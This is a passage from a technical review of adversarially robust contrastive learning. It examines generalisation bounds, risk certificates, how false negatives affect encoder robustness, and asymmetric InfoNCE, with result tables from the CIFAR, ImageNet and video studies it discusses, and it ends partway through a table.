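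The effects on CIFAR-100 are smaller. The best penalty raised robust accuracy under PGD from 78.49% to 79.55% at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and from 73.01% to 73.16% at $\varepsilon=0.02$. One entry must be a misprint, since it lists 58.53% clean accuracy and 79.44% robust accuracy for the same model. Accuracy is higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which would be very odd if the models were classifying all 100 classes, so the tasks probably had only a few classes each.

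Even a clean result would be weak evidence for the theorem, because the experiment tests a regulariser that the theorem suggested, not the bound itself. Zou and Liu report test accuracy rather than the generalisation gap, so the penalty may have worked by making the training loss easier to minimise. They penalise the sum of the norms, whereas the bound contains their product. Every run, including those with $\lambda=0$, also used weight decay, which already penalises large weights.

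The gains that Zou and Liu found with larger blocks on both datasets are also ambiguous. A tuple contains 21 images with a block size of ten but only three with a block size of one, so the encoder also trains on more data per tuple. Lowering a tighter upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower risk either.

### Wen and colleagues' measurements of the gap

Wen and colleagues came closer to testing their theorem, because they measured a gap between training and test performance. They trained linear encoders on four small tabular datasets and the five-layer network on two image datasets, using PGD with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.4. They then attacked the downstream classifier and took the difference between its AUC on training and test data. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. They ran each experiment ten times and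 plotted means and standard deviations.

| Dataset | Examples | Model | Dimensions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | Linear | 13, 7, 3 |
| A9a | 48,842 | Linear | 123, 62, 31 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | Linear | 57, 29, 14 |
| Waveform | 5,000 | Linear | 21, 11, 6 |
| MNIST | 70,000 | Five layers | 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | Five layers | 64×64×3, 32×32×3, 16×16×3 |

The gap fell as the dimension fell, which agrees with the theorem. But reducing the dimension also discards information, and a classifier that can't learn the training data has a small gap because it does badly on both the training and test sets.

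Enlarging the images is a better test, since a CIFAR-10 photograph at 64×64 contains no more information than the original. The gap was larger for the enlarged images too. However, the first layer then needs four times as many weights, so Zou and Liu's bound also predicts a larger gap. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the attacker's extra freedom from that of the network's extra flexibility.

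In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer, with strengths of 0, 0.05 and 0.15. The theorem directly motivates this penalty, which uses the first-layer norm that matches a pixel-wise attack. Networks without the penalty had larger gaps. Wen and colleagues conclude that regularisation makes the model more robust, but a smaller gap doesn't establish that, because a strong penalty can shrink the gap by lowering training AUC.

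These experiments measure the gap in the AUC of a later classifier, not the gap in the contrastive loss that the theorem bounds. More importantly, neither experiment varies the number of negatives or the number of tuples, so the paper's two main claims, growth like $\log k$ and a fast rate of $1/n$, remain untested. Ghanooni and colleagues also report that experiments on real-world datasets support their logarithmic bounds. That support would be much more informative if the gap in the contrastive loss itself grew logarithmically with $k$ than if it merely stayed below the bound.

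### Fifty thousand images are not fifty thousand tuples

All the calculations so far overstate the sample size by counting 50,000 images as 50,000 independent tuples. In the latent-class model, a tuple with $k$ negatives uses $k+2$ images. If no image is reused, CIFAR-10 provides 16,666 tuples with one negative, or 193 tuples with 256 negatives.

The logarithmic bounds grow logarithmically with the number of negatives $k$ when the number of tuples $n$ is fixed, but a developer usually has a fixed number of images. Raising $k$ from 1 to 256 then leaves 86 times fewer independent tuples, which makes a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ about 9 times larger. Much of the penalty for negatives that these bounds removed therefore returns, and it grows like $\sqrt k$.

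In practice everyone reuses images. Hieu and Ledent (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*, analyse this for labelled data. For each class $c$, they average the loss over every valid tuple that the dataset contains, an estimate known as a U-statistic. These tuples overlap, but one can shuffle the images and cut them into separate tuples that share none. The average over all tuples equals the average over all such shuffles. Each shuffle yields

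$$
N_c=\min\Big(\Big\lfloor \frac{N_c^+}{2}\Big\rfloor,\Big\lfloor\frac{N_c^-}{k}\Big\rfloor\Big)
$$

independent tuples, where $N_c^+$ and $N_c^-$ are the numbers of images inside and outside the class. Averaging over shuffles can't make the estimate worse than a single shuffle, so standard tools for $N_c$ independent tuples apply.

One CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images inside it and 45,000 outside, so $N_c$ is 2,500 with one negative per tuple. With 19 or more negatives per tuple, the number of images outside the class limits $N_c$, which falls to 175 with 256 negatives. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) describes the same limit for problems with very many classes, where $N$ images form only on the order of $N/k$ independent tuples with $k$ negatives each.

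Both analyses concern clean training. The shuffling step should still work when the anchor is attacked, provided the attacker treats each tuple separately, because the worst-case loss is then a function of the tuple. An adversarial version would also need a bound on the flexibility of the family of worst-case losses, and that bound again depends on the number of weights or the dimension.

Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026), in *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, study a different kind of dependence, between several augmentations of one image. Their learner looks for the directions in feature space that augmentations disturb least. It can either pool all the augmentations of every image or keep the data independent by assigning each image to a single augmentation. They prove that the error bound for pooling is never worse, despite the dependence,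 and that for some augmentations, such as masking pixels in a shallow network, the pooling bound shrinks faster as the number of augmentations grows.

Their model has no negative samples and no attacker. It takes the augmentations as given, whereas an attacker designs each perturbation for a particular encoder. To include an attacker, the model would have to use the largest disturbance instead of the average one, and the perturbation that causes the largest disturbance would change with the directions the learner selects.

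### Certificates for SimCLR

SimCLR creates dependence within each batch because every image serves as a negative for all the others. The batches are independent, so one could treat each batch as a single observation, but 10,000 images in batches of 250 give only 40 observations. *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning* (van Elst and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) presents two better ways to handle the dependence.

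Their first certificate relies on the fact that no single image matters much. Replacing one of $n$ images can change its own loss by up to $4/t$. It also changes the loss of the other $m-1$ anchors in its batch, but only slightly, because it is one negative among many. Altogether the average loss changes by at most $C/n$, with

$$
C=\frac4t+(m-1)\ln\frac{m-1+e^{2/t}}{m}.
$$

For $m=250$, $C$ is 10.3 at a temperature of 1 and about 1,140 at 0.2. McDiarmid's inequality uses this limit to bound how far the average can be from its expected value. The second certificate replaces the sum over an anchor's negatives with its expected value plus a safety margin, which makes the terms for different anchors independent.

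Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar kept the PAC-Bayes penalty small by training the reference distribution over networks on 80% of the images and computing the certificate on the rest. The penalty divided by the number of images was about 0.0013. The table gives their results for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with certificates that hold with 96% probability. The zero-one risk is the probability that a random negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is. The last column uses the first method.

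| Temperature | Test loss | First certificate | Second certificate | Best with independent batches | Test zero-one risk | Certified zero-one risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 7.10 | 0.060 | 0.129 |
| 0.7 | 4.64 | 5.33 | 5.49 | 7.56 | 0.043 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 4.26 | 6.27 | 5.49 | 7.96 | 0.032 | 0.107 |
| 0.2 | 2.71 | 43.78 | 6.22 | 9.45 | 0.020 | 0.093 |

These certificates are much better than those of an earlier method, based on a different measure of dependence, which certified a zero-one risk of about 3. That bound is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1. At a temperature of 1, the loss certificate of 5.20 only just rules out guessing, since an encoder that maps every image to the same vector has a loss of $\ln 250=5.52$. It is well below the largest possible loss, $2/t+\ln m$, which is 7.5 at that temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, neither loss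 certificate rules out guessing. The zero-one certificates are much stronger, since guessing gives a zero-one risk of 0.5.

Much of this success comes from the held-out images. For a single encoder trained on 40,000 images and tested on the other 10,000, McDiarmid's inequality alone would give a bound only 0.025 above the measured zero-one risk. The certificates are therefore good evidence that these encoders work on new images, but they explain little about why training produced a good encoder.

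They also don't extend to classification. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar's bound on the downstream cross-entropy is 4.03 at a temperature of 0.7 and 4.61 at 0.2, while the measured values are 1.84 and 1.75. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.30, so even without an attacker, the bound becomes vacuous in the step from the contrastive loss to the classifier.

### What a certificate under attack would need

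Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar consider only clean inputs, but their first method looks easy to extend to attacked images. The constant $C$ relies only on similarities lying between $-1$ and 1, which also holds under attack. For any fixed perturbations of the other images, replacing one image still changes the average loss by at most $C/n$. Taking the maximum over perturbations doesn't raise this limit, so it also applies to the worst-case loss. The rest of the proof treats the loss as a function of independent images and applies unchanged.

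The second method's safety allowance covers the sum over negatives only for an anchor fixed in advance. An attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the negatives, so the allowance would have to work for all perturbations at once. For a grid with only two points per dimension, it would grow from about 80 to 1,900 at a temperature of 1, even though the sum itself can't exceed 677.

The first method still needs the true worst-case loss on the held-out images, which PGD may underestimate. Certifying the loss that PGD finds doesn't work well either, because replacing a single negative could change the perturbation that PGD finds for every anchor in the batch, and $C$ could then be as large as 1,000 instead of 10.3. A verification method that bounds the features over all permitted perturbations would bound the worst-case loss, but loose bounds on the features would make the certificate vacuous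 again.

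## How false negatives make features easier to attack

The newer sample-size bounds hardly depend on the number of negatives, but the expected number of false negatives per anchor, $k\tau$, grows with it. The table uses 255 negatives, the number each anchor has in a batch of 256 images if every other image appears once.

| Equally common classes | Expected false negatives | Chance of at least one | Share of repulsion, $t=0.5$ | Share of repulsion, $t=0.1$ |
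|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.5 | nearly 100% | 23% | 94% |
| 100 | 2.55 | 92% | 2.7% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 23% | 0.3% | 9% |

InfoNCE pushes the anchor away from each negative in proportion to that negative's softmax probability, so images more similar to the anchor count for more. The last two columns reflect this weighting, assuming that images of the same class have a similarity of 0.5 and all others 0. At a low temperature, false negatives can then account for most of the push even when they are rare.

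Averages over classes also hide differences between them, so *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* gives each class its own collision probability. An anchor from a class that makes up half the images has about 128 false negatives, while an anchor from a class that makes up 1% has two or three.

### What a false negative contributes to the loss

Take one negative and suppose it comes from the anchor's class. In the latent-class model, the positive and the negative are then independent draws from the same distribution, and swapping them flips the sign of the margin $v$. Averaging the base-2 logistic loss over both orders gives the colliding part of the risk:

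$$
S_{=}=1+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2\cosh(v/2)\big].
$$

The 1 is the loss from guessing, and no encoder can reduce it. The other part is zero only if every image in the class has the same inner product with the anchor. Margins of $\pm1$ add 0.17 to the loss, and margins of $\pm2$ add 0.63.

To bound $S_{=}-1$, Arora and colleagues measure the spread within classes by

$$
s(f)=\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sqrt{\|\Sigma_c\|}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D_c}\|f(x)\|\Big],
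$$

where $\|\Sigma_c\|$ is the variance of the class's features in the direction in which they vary most. The average weights each class by its squared frequency, because common classes collide more often. The bound is a constant times $s(f)$, and for the logistic loss the constant is about 1, since $\log_2\cosh(v/2)$ is at most $0.72|v|$. With $k$ negatives and many more classes than that, the weight on $s(f)$ in their bound is roughly $k$ divided by the number of classes.

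This part of the loss doesn't compare images from different classes, so reducing it does nothing to separate the classes. For example, an encoder that maps every image to the same vector minimises it.

In this model, false negatives at least favour compact classes, but with augmented positives they favour spread-out ones. If two views of a photograph have the same feature of length 1, the margin is 1 minus the similarity between the photograph and the false negative. The loss is 1 if the two photographs have identical features, 0.45 if their features are at right angles and 0.18 if they are opposite. Training therefore reduces the loss by pushing the features of two dog photographs apart. SimCLR, RoCL and ACL all use augmented positives.

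### What an attack adds

An instance-wise attack on the anchor follows the gradient of InfoNCE. Using plain inner products for similarity, that gradient points in the direction

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\,\big(f(x_i^-)-f(x^+)\big)
$$

in feature space, where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of negative $i$. A pull towards another picture of the anchor's class usually leaves a later classifier's decision unchanged, but it uses up part of the permitted perturbation.

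Suppose the combined pull of the false negatives is at right angles to that of the true negatives. If the two pulls are equally strong, 71% of the feature shift goes in the harmful direction. If the false negatives pull three times as hard, 32% does. The encoder then trains against a weaker attack than the limit $\varepsilon$ suggests, and it learns to resist harmless changes. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes a similar point about adversarial training for a detector of faulty products, where spurious negative pairs misdirect perturbations that should cross from one group to the other.

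On CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon=8/255$, a classifier built on Ghofrani and colleagues' adversarially trained contrastive encoder had 42.4% accuracy when the attack targeted the contrastive loss, but only 7.8% when it targeted the finished classifier. They also trained an encoder with supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), which uses labels to treat every image of the anchor's class as a positive and only images of other classes as negatives. The gap was much smaller with this encoder, at 30.0% and 17.1%. False negatives probably explain little of the difference between the two gaps, since only one negative in a hundred is false on CIFAR-100. A SupCon attack also pushes the anchor away from other images of its class, which makes it much more like a label-based attack.

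### Three steps from false negatives to small margins

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that false negatives make an encoder vulnerable even when its training involves no attack. Their argument has three steps.

1. Because of false negatives, training spreads individual images evenly over the sphere of unit-length features.
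2. An even spread of images leaves the classes poorly separated.
3. Poorly separated classes leave images close to decision boundaries, where a small perturbation can push them across.

The proved part of the first step comes from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Alignment means that the two views of an image have similar features, and uniformity means that features cover the sphere evenly. As the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE minus $\ln k$ converges to

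$$
-\frac1t\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/t}\Big],
$$

with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and a perfectly uniform distribution minimises the second if some encoder can produce one. With a finite set of photographs no encoder can achieve both, because perfect alignment puts all views of a photograph at one point and leaves gaps between the points.

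Gupta and colleagues misstate this limit. Their second term averages the logarithm of each pair's similarity score, which amounts to averaging the inner products. As Wang and Isola note, any distribution with a mean of zero minimises that average. Two tight clusters at opposite ends of the sphere would minimise it, so the printed formula, unlike the original theorem, doesn't imply an even spread.

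The theorem also doesn't mention classes, so it doesn't show that false negatives are the cause. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) later studied a loss that uses labels only to delete same-class negatives, called negatives-only supervised contrastive learning (NSCL). If the classes are balanced, the features have enough dimensions and the encoder can assign any feature to any image, every minimum of NSCL puts all images of a class at one point and spaces the class centres as far apart as possible. So at the optimum, false negatives stop a class from collapsing to a point.

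### Testing the sphere-area argument

In the second step, Gupta and colleagues divide the surface area of the sphere so that each of the $C$ classes gets a share $1/C$ and each of the $N$ images a share $1/N$. They treat these areas as distances and conclude that the ratio of between-class to within-class distance is about $N/C$ for self-supervised training. For supervised training, the ratio grows without limit because images of a class can move arbitrarily close together.

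On CIFAR-10, $N/C$ is 5,000, but the measured ratio was 1.19. One reason for the mismatch is that $N/C$ is a ratio of areas rather than distances. With 128 features, the width of a patch grows only as the 127th root of its area, so an area ratio of 5,000 means a width ratio of 1.07. The argument also uses the spacing between neighbouring images in place of the far larger average distance within a class.

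The conclusion holds for a different reason. If features are perfectly uniform in 128 dimensions, the average feature of a class containing a tenth of the images has length at most 0.155, so two images of the same class have an average similarity of at most 0.024. The features of almost all pairs of images are then nearly at right angles, whether or not the images share a class, and the ratio can't exceed about 1.01. The measured ratio is 1.19, which suggests that real contrastive features are not fully uniform.

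The conclusion fails in two dimensions, where ten classes can each occupy their own tenth of a circle, giving perfect uniformity and a ratio above 5. Wang and Isola's plots of CIFAR-10 features on a circle show a mild version of this. The features spread evenly overall, but individual classes still cluster.

The third step is heuristic. A linear classifier keeps its decision as long as the attack moves the features by less than their distance to the boundary, according to the feature-shift argument of Nern and colleagues. Wider separation therefore helps only if the encoder doesn't also become more sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Gupta and colleagues appeal to the smoothness of deep classifiers, but smoothness can differ between training methods.

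### The CIFAR comparison

To isolate the effect of the loss, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs with three losses and nearly the same augmentations, and averaged the results over five runs. They did not use attacks in training. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within classes for SupCon, and 1.19 times for self-supervised contrastive learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacks are FGSM at $8/255$ and AutoAttack (AA) at only $1/255$.

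| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | FGSM | AA | CIFAR-100 clean | FGSM | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 74.9 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 92.7 | 26.8 | 13.7 | 68.9 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The self-supervised network did worst under all six attacks on each dataset. SupCon did best on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it trailed cross-entropy under five of the six attacks, so a loss that pulls each class together doesn't reliably make a network more robust.

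Comparing the two datasets also gives a rough test of the cause, but the result depends on the supervised baseline. A negative is ten times less likely to be false on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so if false negatives are the cause, the self-supervised network should fall less far behind on CIFAR-100. Against SupCon, the gap does narrow for five of the six attacks. Under AutoAttack, the share of correct answers that the self-supervised network keeps is 58% of SupCon's share on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. Against cross-entropy, the gap widens for all six attacks, and the corresponding figure under AutoAttack falls from 76% to 70%.

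Separation also offers no protection at the usual attack size. Under PGD at $8/255$, the supervised and self-supervised CIFAR-10 networks both had 0.0% accuracy, while a network trained adversarially with RoCL had 43.6%.

### ImageNet, video and encoders without negatives

Gupta and colleagues then tested published ImageNet encoders, including some that use no negatives. SwAV assigns images to clusters and requires the clusters to be equal in size. BYOL and DINO train a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. MoCo v3 is contrastive but also uses such a copy. The attacks are very small, either a quarter of a unit or one unit on the 0–255 pixel scale.

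| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.7% | 28.2% | 0.7% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.0% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.6% | 32.6% | 1.9% | 17.3% |
| Vision transformer | Supervised | 81.1% | 59.6% | 27.5% | 47.0% |
| Vision transformer | MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 39.9% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
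| Vision transformer | DINO | 78.0% | 58.0% | 14.1% | 51.5% |

SimCLR and MoCo v3 are less robust than their supervised counterparts, and BYOL is slightly more robust, as the argument predicts. SwAV fits the argument less well because it has no pairwise negatives and hence no false ones. Gupta and colleagues count it as support because its equal-sized clusters also produce uniformity, but if uniformity makes SwAV vulnerable, removing false negatives isn't enough to fix the vulnerability. DINO matches the supervised transformer under the smaller PGD attack and beats it under AutoAttack, but has only half the supervised model's accuracy under the larger PGD attack.

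The methods ranked similarly under ordinary image damage. Under mild blur, noise and fog, SimCLR's relative loss of accuracy was 33% larger than the supervised network's, SwAV's was 12% larger, and BYOL's was about the same. SimCLR performed well under changes in brightness and contrast, which resemble its own augmentations.

TCLR, a contrastive method for video, was more accurate than a supervised network on clean clips but less accurate under attack. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, TCLR reached 75.5% on clean clips and 4.0% under AutoAttack at $1/255$, while the supervised network reached 59.4% and 12.6%. On HMDB51, another action dataset, TCLR reached 47.6% and 2.0%, while the supervised network reached 24.8% and 6.2%. So TCLR's lower robustness can't simply be a result of worse features for clean inputs.

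*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* contradicts the ImageNet findings. Across the paper's attacks, a supervised ResNet-50 lost an average of 55% of its accuracy, compared with 53% for SimCLR, 48% for BYOL, 46% for MoCo v3, 57% for SwAV and 55% for DINO. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the disagreement, because this average includes universal perturbations, which are single patterns that the attacker adds to every image. Architecture also matters, since MoCo v3 was less robust as a transformer than as a ResNet in the same study, and Gupta and colleagues tested only the transformer.

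The same study compared three versions of MoCo, all of which use negatives chosen without labels. The first lost 71% of its accuracy under attack, the second 52% and the third 46%. The researchers attribute the smaller losses mainly to a nonlinear projection head in the second version and an extra prediction head in the third. This attribution is uncertain because the published models differ in several ways at once, but false negatives alone clearly don't determine how robust a contrastive encoder is.

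### Removing suspected false negatives

In *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) had already tried to improve clean accuracy by identifying false negatives. They compare each negative with several extra crops of the anchor's photograph, because a negative showing a close-up of fur may match a crop of a dog's side better than a crop of its head. On ImageNet, they identify false negatives with about 40% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for random choice.

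Dropping two suspected false negatives out of 8,190 negatives changed clean accuracy by as much as one percentage point, even though about eight of the 8,190 should be false negatives. A few images can have this effect because the most similar negatives are weighted most heavily. In another experiment, dropping suspected false negatives raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.4%, and treating them as extra positives raised it to 68.2%. Treating them as positives is riskier, because it made results worse when the detections were less reliable.

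Gupta and colleagues' version, adaptive false-negative cancellation, works as follows.

1. Compute the similarity between the anchor and every other image in the batch.
2. Drop the images whose similarity exceeds a threshold from the negatives.
3. Start with a high threshold, such as 0.99, because early features are unreliable.
4. Lower the threshold gradually, for example to 0.7, as the features improve.

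The paper is inconsistent about what happens to the dropped images. It counts them as positives when defining the loss, but later rejects that option because early mistakes would reduce robustness. The later passage fits the method's name better.

In the table below, which is for CIFAR-10, IFND is an earlier method that finds false negatives by clustering.

| Training, without attacks | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
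|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| With Huynh and colleagues' method | 94.9% | 28.6% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| With IFND | 95.1% | 29.2% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| Fixed threshold of 0.9 | 93.1% | 30.1% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| Threshold falling from 0.99 to 0.7 | 93.5% | 33.6% | 19.3% | 8.7% |
| SupCon | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

The adaptive threshold closes 53% to 61% of the gap to SupCon under these attacks. The two earlier methods have better clean accuracy but are less robust. If the methods differed only in how many false negatives they removed, we would expect clean and robust accuracy to improve together, so how and when a method removes them apparently matters too.

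The gains are smaller in adversarial contrastive training. With RoCL, adaptive cancellation raised standard accuracy from 86.0% to 87.9% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at $8/255$ from 40.8% to 43.1%. With ACL, standard accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.9% and robust accuracy from 39.8% to 41.3%. The paper's headline figure of about 5% is a relative improvement. Some of the gain in robust accuracy comes from classifying more clean images correctly. If the same share of correctly classified images had survived the attack, robust accuracy would still have risen by 0.9 points for RoCL and 0.8 for ACL. The remaining 1.4 and 0.7 points come from better resistance to the attack.

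A similarity threshold can also remove the wrong images. A cat that looks much like the anchor dog is a true negative, and it is the kind of image towards which an attacker would push the dog. *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) learns a separate threshold for each anchor, so that a chosen fraction of the whole dataset lies above it. It still needs someone to choose the fraction, and it acknowledges that the benefit depends on how the downstream task defines a false negative. Two breeds of dog are the same class in one task and different classes in another. (Debiased losses avoid identifying individual images and correct only for their expected share.)

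### When the self-supervised loss is almost supervised

If false negatives become rare as classes multiply, their effect on training should fade. Luthra and colleagues prove this for the value of the loss. They use a variant of InfoNCE that leaves the positive out of the denominator, and compare it with NSCL, which also leaves out the same-class negatives. With cosine similarity and no temperature, a same-class term in the denominator is at most $e$ and any other term is at least $1/e$. For $C$ balanced classes, deleting the same-class terms therefore lowers the loss by at most

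$$
\ln\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big),
$$

which is 0.60 for ten classes, 0.07 for a hundred and 0.007 for a thousand. A temperature $t$ would replace $e^2$ by $e^{2/t}$. At $t=0.5$ the three values become 1.96, 0.44 and 0.05, and at $t=0.1$ the bound is useless even for a thousand classes.

This closeness implies little about robustness. The bound holds for every way of dividing the images into $C$ equal groups, including random groups that nobody would expect an encoder to separate. Luthra and colleagues also point out that nearly equal losses do not imply similar encoders. On CIFAR-10, linear probes trained with 100 labelled images per class reached 86.3% accuracy on their self-supervised encoder and 95.6% on their NSCL encoder. On CIFAR-100, even with a hundred classes, the self-supervised encoder still had lower clean accuracy, at 61.7% compared with 73.7%.

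Their analysis of linear probes raises a more serious objection to the second and third steps of Gupta and colleagues' argument. They found that a class's spread along the line joining two class centres matters more for classification than its total spread. Self-supervised training reduced the total spread only modestly but cut the spread along that line by about a factor of ten. Gupta and colleagues' ratio of distances can't show this difference. If 128 features vary equally in every direction, a ratio of 1.19 still places the midpoint between two class centres about five standard deviations from each, so clean images would almost never lie near the boundary. An attack could still push them there if it could move their features far enough.

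In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) trained encoders from the same starting weights, with the same batches and augmentations. They compared the encoders' features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two encoders arrange the images in the same way. After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the self-supervised encoder had a CKA of 0.87 with the NSCL encoder and 0.043 with the SupCon encoder.

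The 1.98 in Gupta and colleagues' comparison comes from SupCon, which differs from self-supervised training by removing false negatives and pulling images of the same class together. On Tiny-ImageNet, removing false negatives changed the arrangement of features only slightly, so most of the difference came from the added attraction. If the same is true of robustness, self-supervised training is less robust than SupCon largely because it lacks this attraction. Neither paper on NSCL measures robustness, but training an NSCL encoder in the same CIFAR setup and attacking it would separate the two causes.

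Self-supervised and NSCL features are more similar when there are more classes and when the temperature is higher, but they become less similar when training continues much longer. The temperature effect fits the table at the start of this section, where false negatives account for far more of the repulsion at $t=0.1$ than at $t=0.5$. The theorem predicts the effects of class count and temperature, but its bound becomes vacuous after the first few epochs of large-scale training.

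### Contrastive and supervised features after adversarial training

All the comparisons between supervised and self-supervised losses so far use encoders trained without attacks. In that setting, Ghofrani and colleagues also found that contrastive learning was less robust than the supervised methods, and that adding a loss that uses labels improved its robustness. When they trained all the encoders adversarially, the features became much more alike across the three kinds of training, which might suggest that any disadvantage from false negatives disappears.

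The accuracies suggest the opposite. With a frozen encoder and a classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under PGD at $8/255$ was 11.9% for the contrastive encoder and 32.5% for supervised adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 7.8% and 14.8%. The 11.9% is far below the roughly 40% that Kim and colleagues and Xing and colleagues measured for RoCL on CIFAR-10, perhaps because Ghofrani and colleagues trained for only 200 epochs, so the size of the gap is doubtful. Still, features can be similar by CKA and differ greatly in robustness, so the 0.87 on Tiny-ImageNet does not imply equal robustness.

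The ranking reversed when Ghofrani and colleagues retrained the whole network on attacked, labelled images. The network that started from the contrastive encoder then had higher standard and robust accuracy than the supervised ones. In the frozen contrastive encoder, the features of clean and attacked images had diverged in the middle layers, and retraining reduced that divergence. Retraining with labels can apparently repair any damage false negatives do in the first phase, provided that the encoder is not frozen.

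## Asymmetric InfoNCE and the problem of misleading adversarial positives

Yu and colleagues describe a problem with the images that the loss pulls together, whereas false negatives concern the images it pushes apart. The problem arises only when training uses attacked images. In RoCL and most later methods, an attacked copy of an image serves as an extra positive, so training pulls the clean image and its attacked copy towards each other. But the attacker chose the perturbation to make the copy's features less like the original's and more like those of other images. Pulling the clean image towards the copy therefore also moves it towards those other images, while the negative terms of the loss push it away from them. Yu and colleagues call this conflict identity confusion.

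Contrastive learning assumes that two views of an image keep its semantic identity, as *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* points out. A crop may violate this assumption by chance, but an adversarial attack is optimized to do so. A person still sees the same object in the attacked image, so the identity changes only in the encoder's features.

### Three points in the plane

Put the anchor's feature at $z=(1,0)$ on the unit circle and a negative at $n=(0,1)$. The attack has moved the positive to $a=(0.28,0.96)$, 74 degrees from its own original and 16 degrees from the negative. With inner products for similarity, InfoNCE moves the anchor in the direction

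$$
\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\,(a-n_i),
$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of negative $i$. Features have length 1, so the anchor can only move along the circle, and at $(1,0)$ only the vertical part of each force counts.

At a temperature of 0.5, the attacked positive pulls the anchor up with a force of 0.698 and the negative pushes it down with a force of 0.727. The two nearly cancel, leaving a net downward force of 0.029. With a clean positive at $(0.96,-0.28)$, both forces point down and add up to 0.327, more than ten times as much.

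With more negatives, the anchor can move towards a nearby negative $n$. The pull towards the positive has the combined weight of all the negatives, but only $n$ opposes it. Suppose there are ten more negatives at $(-1,0)$, directly opposite the anchor. They exert no vertical force, but they raise the upward pull to 1.101 and reduce the push from $n$ to 0.487. The anchor then moves up, towards $n$, with a net force of 0.614.

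The update also moves the attacked copy towards the anchor, which is useful because it teaches the encoder to undo the attack. The harm comes from the anchor moving towards the attacked copy.

### How this differs from a false negative

A false negative is a mislabelled pair. The features of both images may be perfectly sensible, and deleting the pair fixes the mistake.

An adversarial positive is correctly labeled, because it is a copy of the anchor, but the attack has moved its feature too far from the anchor's. Deleting the pair would remove the confusion, but also the training signal for robustness. The problem should shrink during training, whereas a fixed share of random negatives will always be false. By the triangle inequality, an attacked copy can be nearer to another image than to its own original only if the attack moves it at least half the distance between the two originals.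 In the example, that distance is 1.41 and the attack moves the copy by 1.2. An encoder that kept the shift below 0.7 would prevent this confusion.

The two problems can partly cancel each other. If the attack moves the features of one dog image towards those of another dog, pulling the positive pair together also brings closer two images that a later classifier needs to put in the same class. Yu and colleagues still count this as identity confusion because they treat each photograph as its own identity, although it may not harm the classifier.

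### The general loss

Yu and colleagues' asymmetric InfoNCE, or A-InfoNCE, gives every pair its own weight and replaces the similarity measure with one that can treat its two inputs differently:

$$
\mathcal L^{\mathrm{asym}}=-\log\frac{\lambda^{p}\,\exp(\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z,z^+)/t)}{\lambda^{p}\,\exp(\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z,z^+)/t)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i^{n}\,\exp(\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z,z_i^-)/t)} .
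$$

Here $z$, $z^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the anchor, the positive and the negatives. Several known losses are special cases.

| Positives | Similarity | Weights | Resulting loss |
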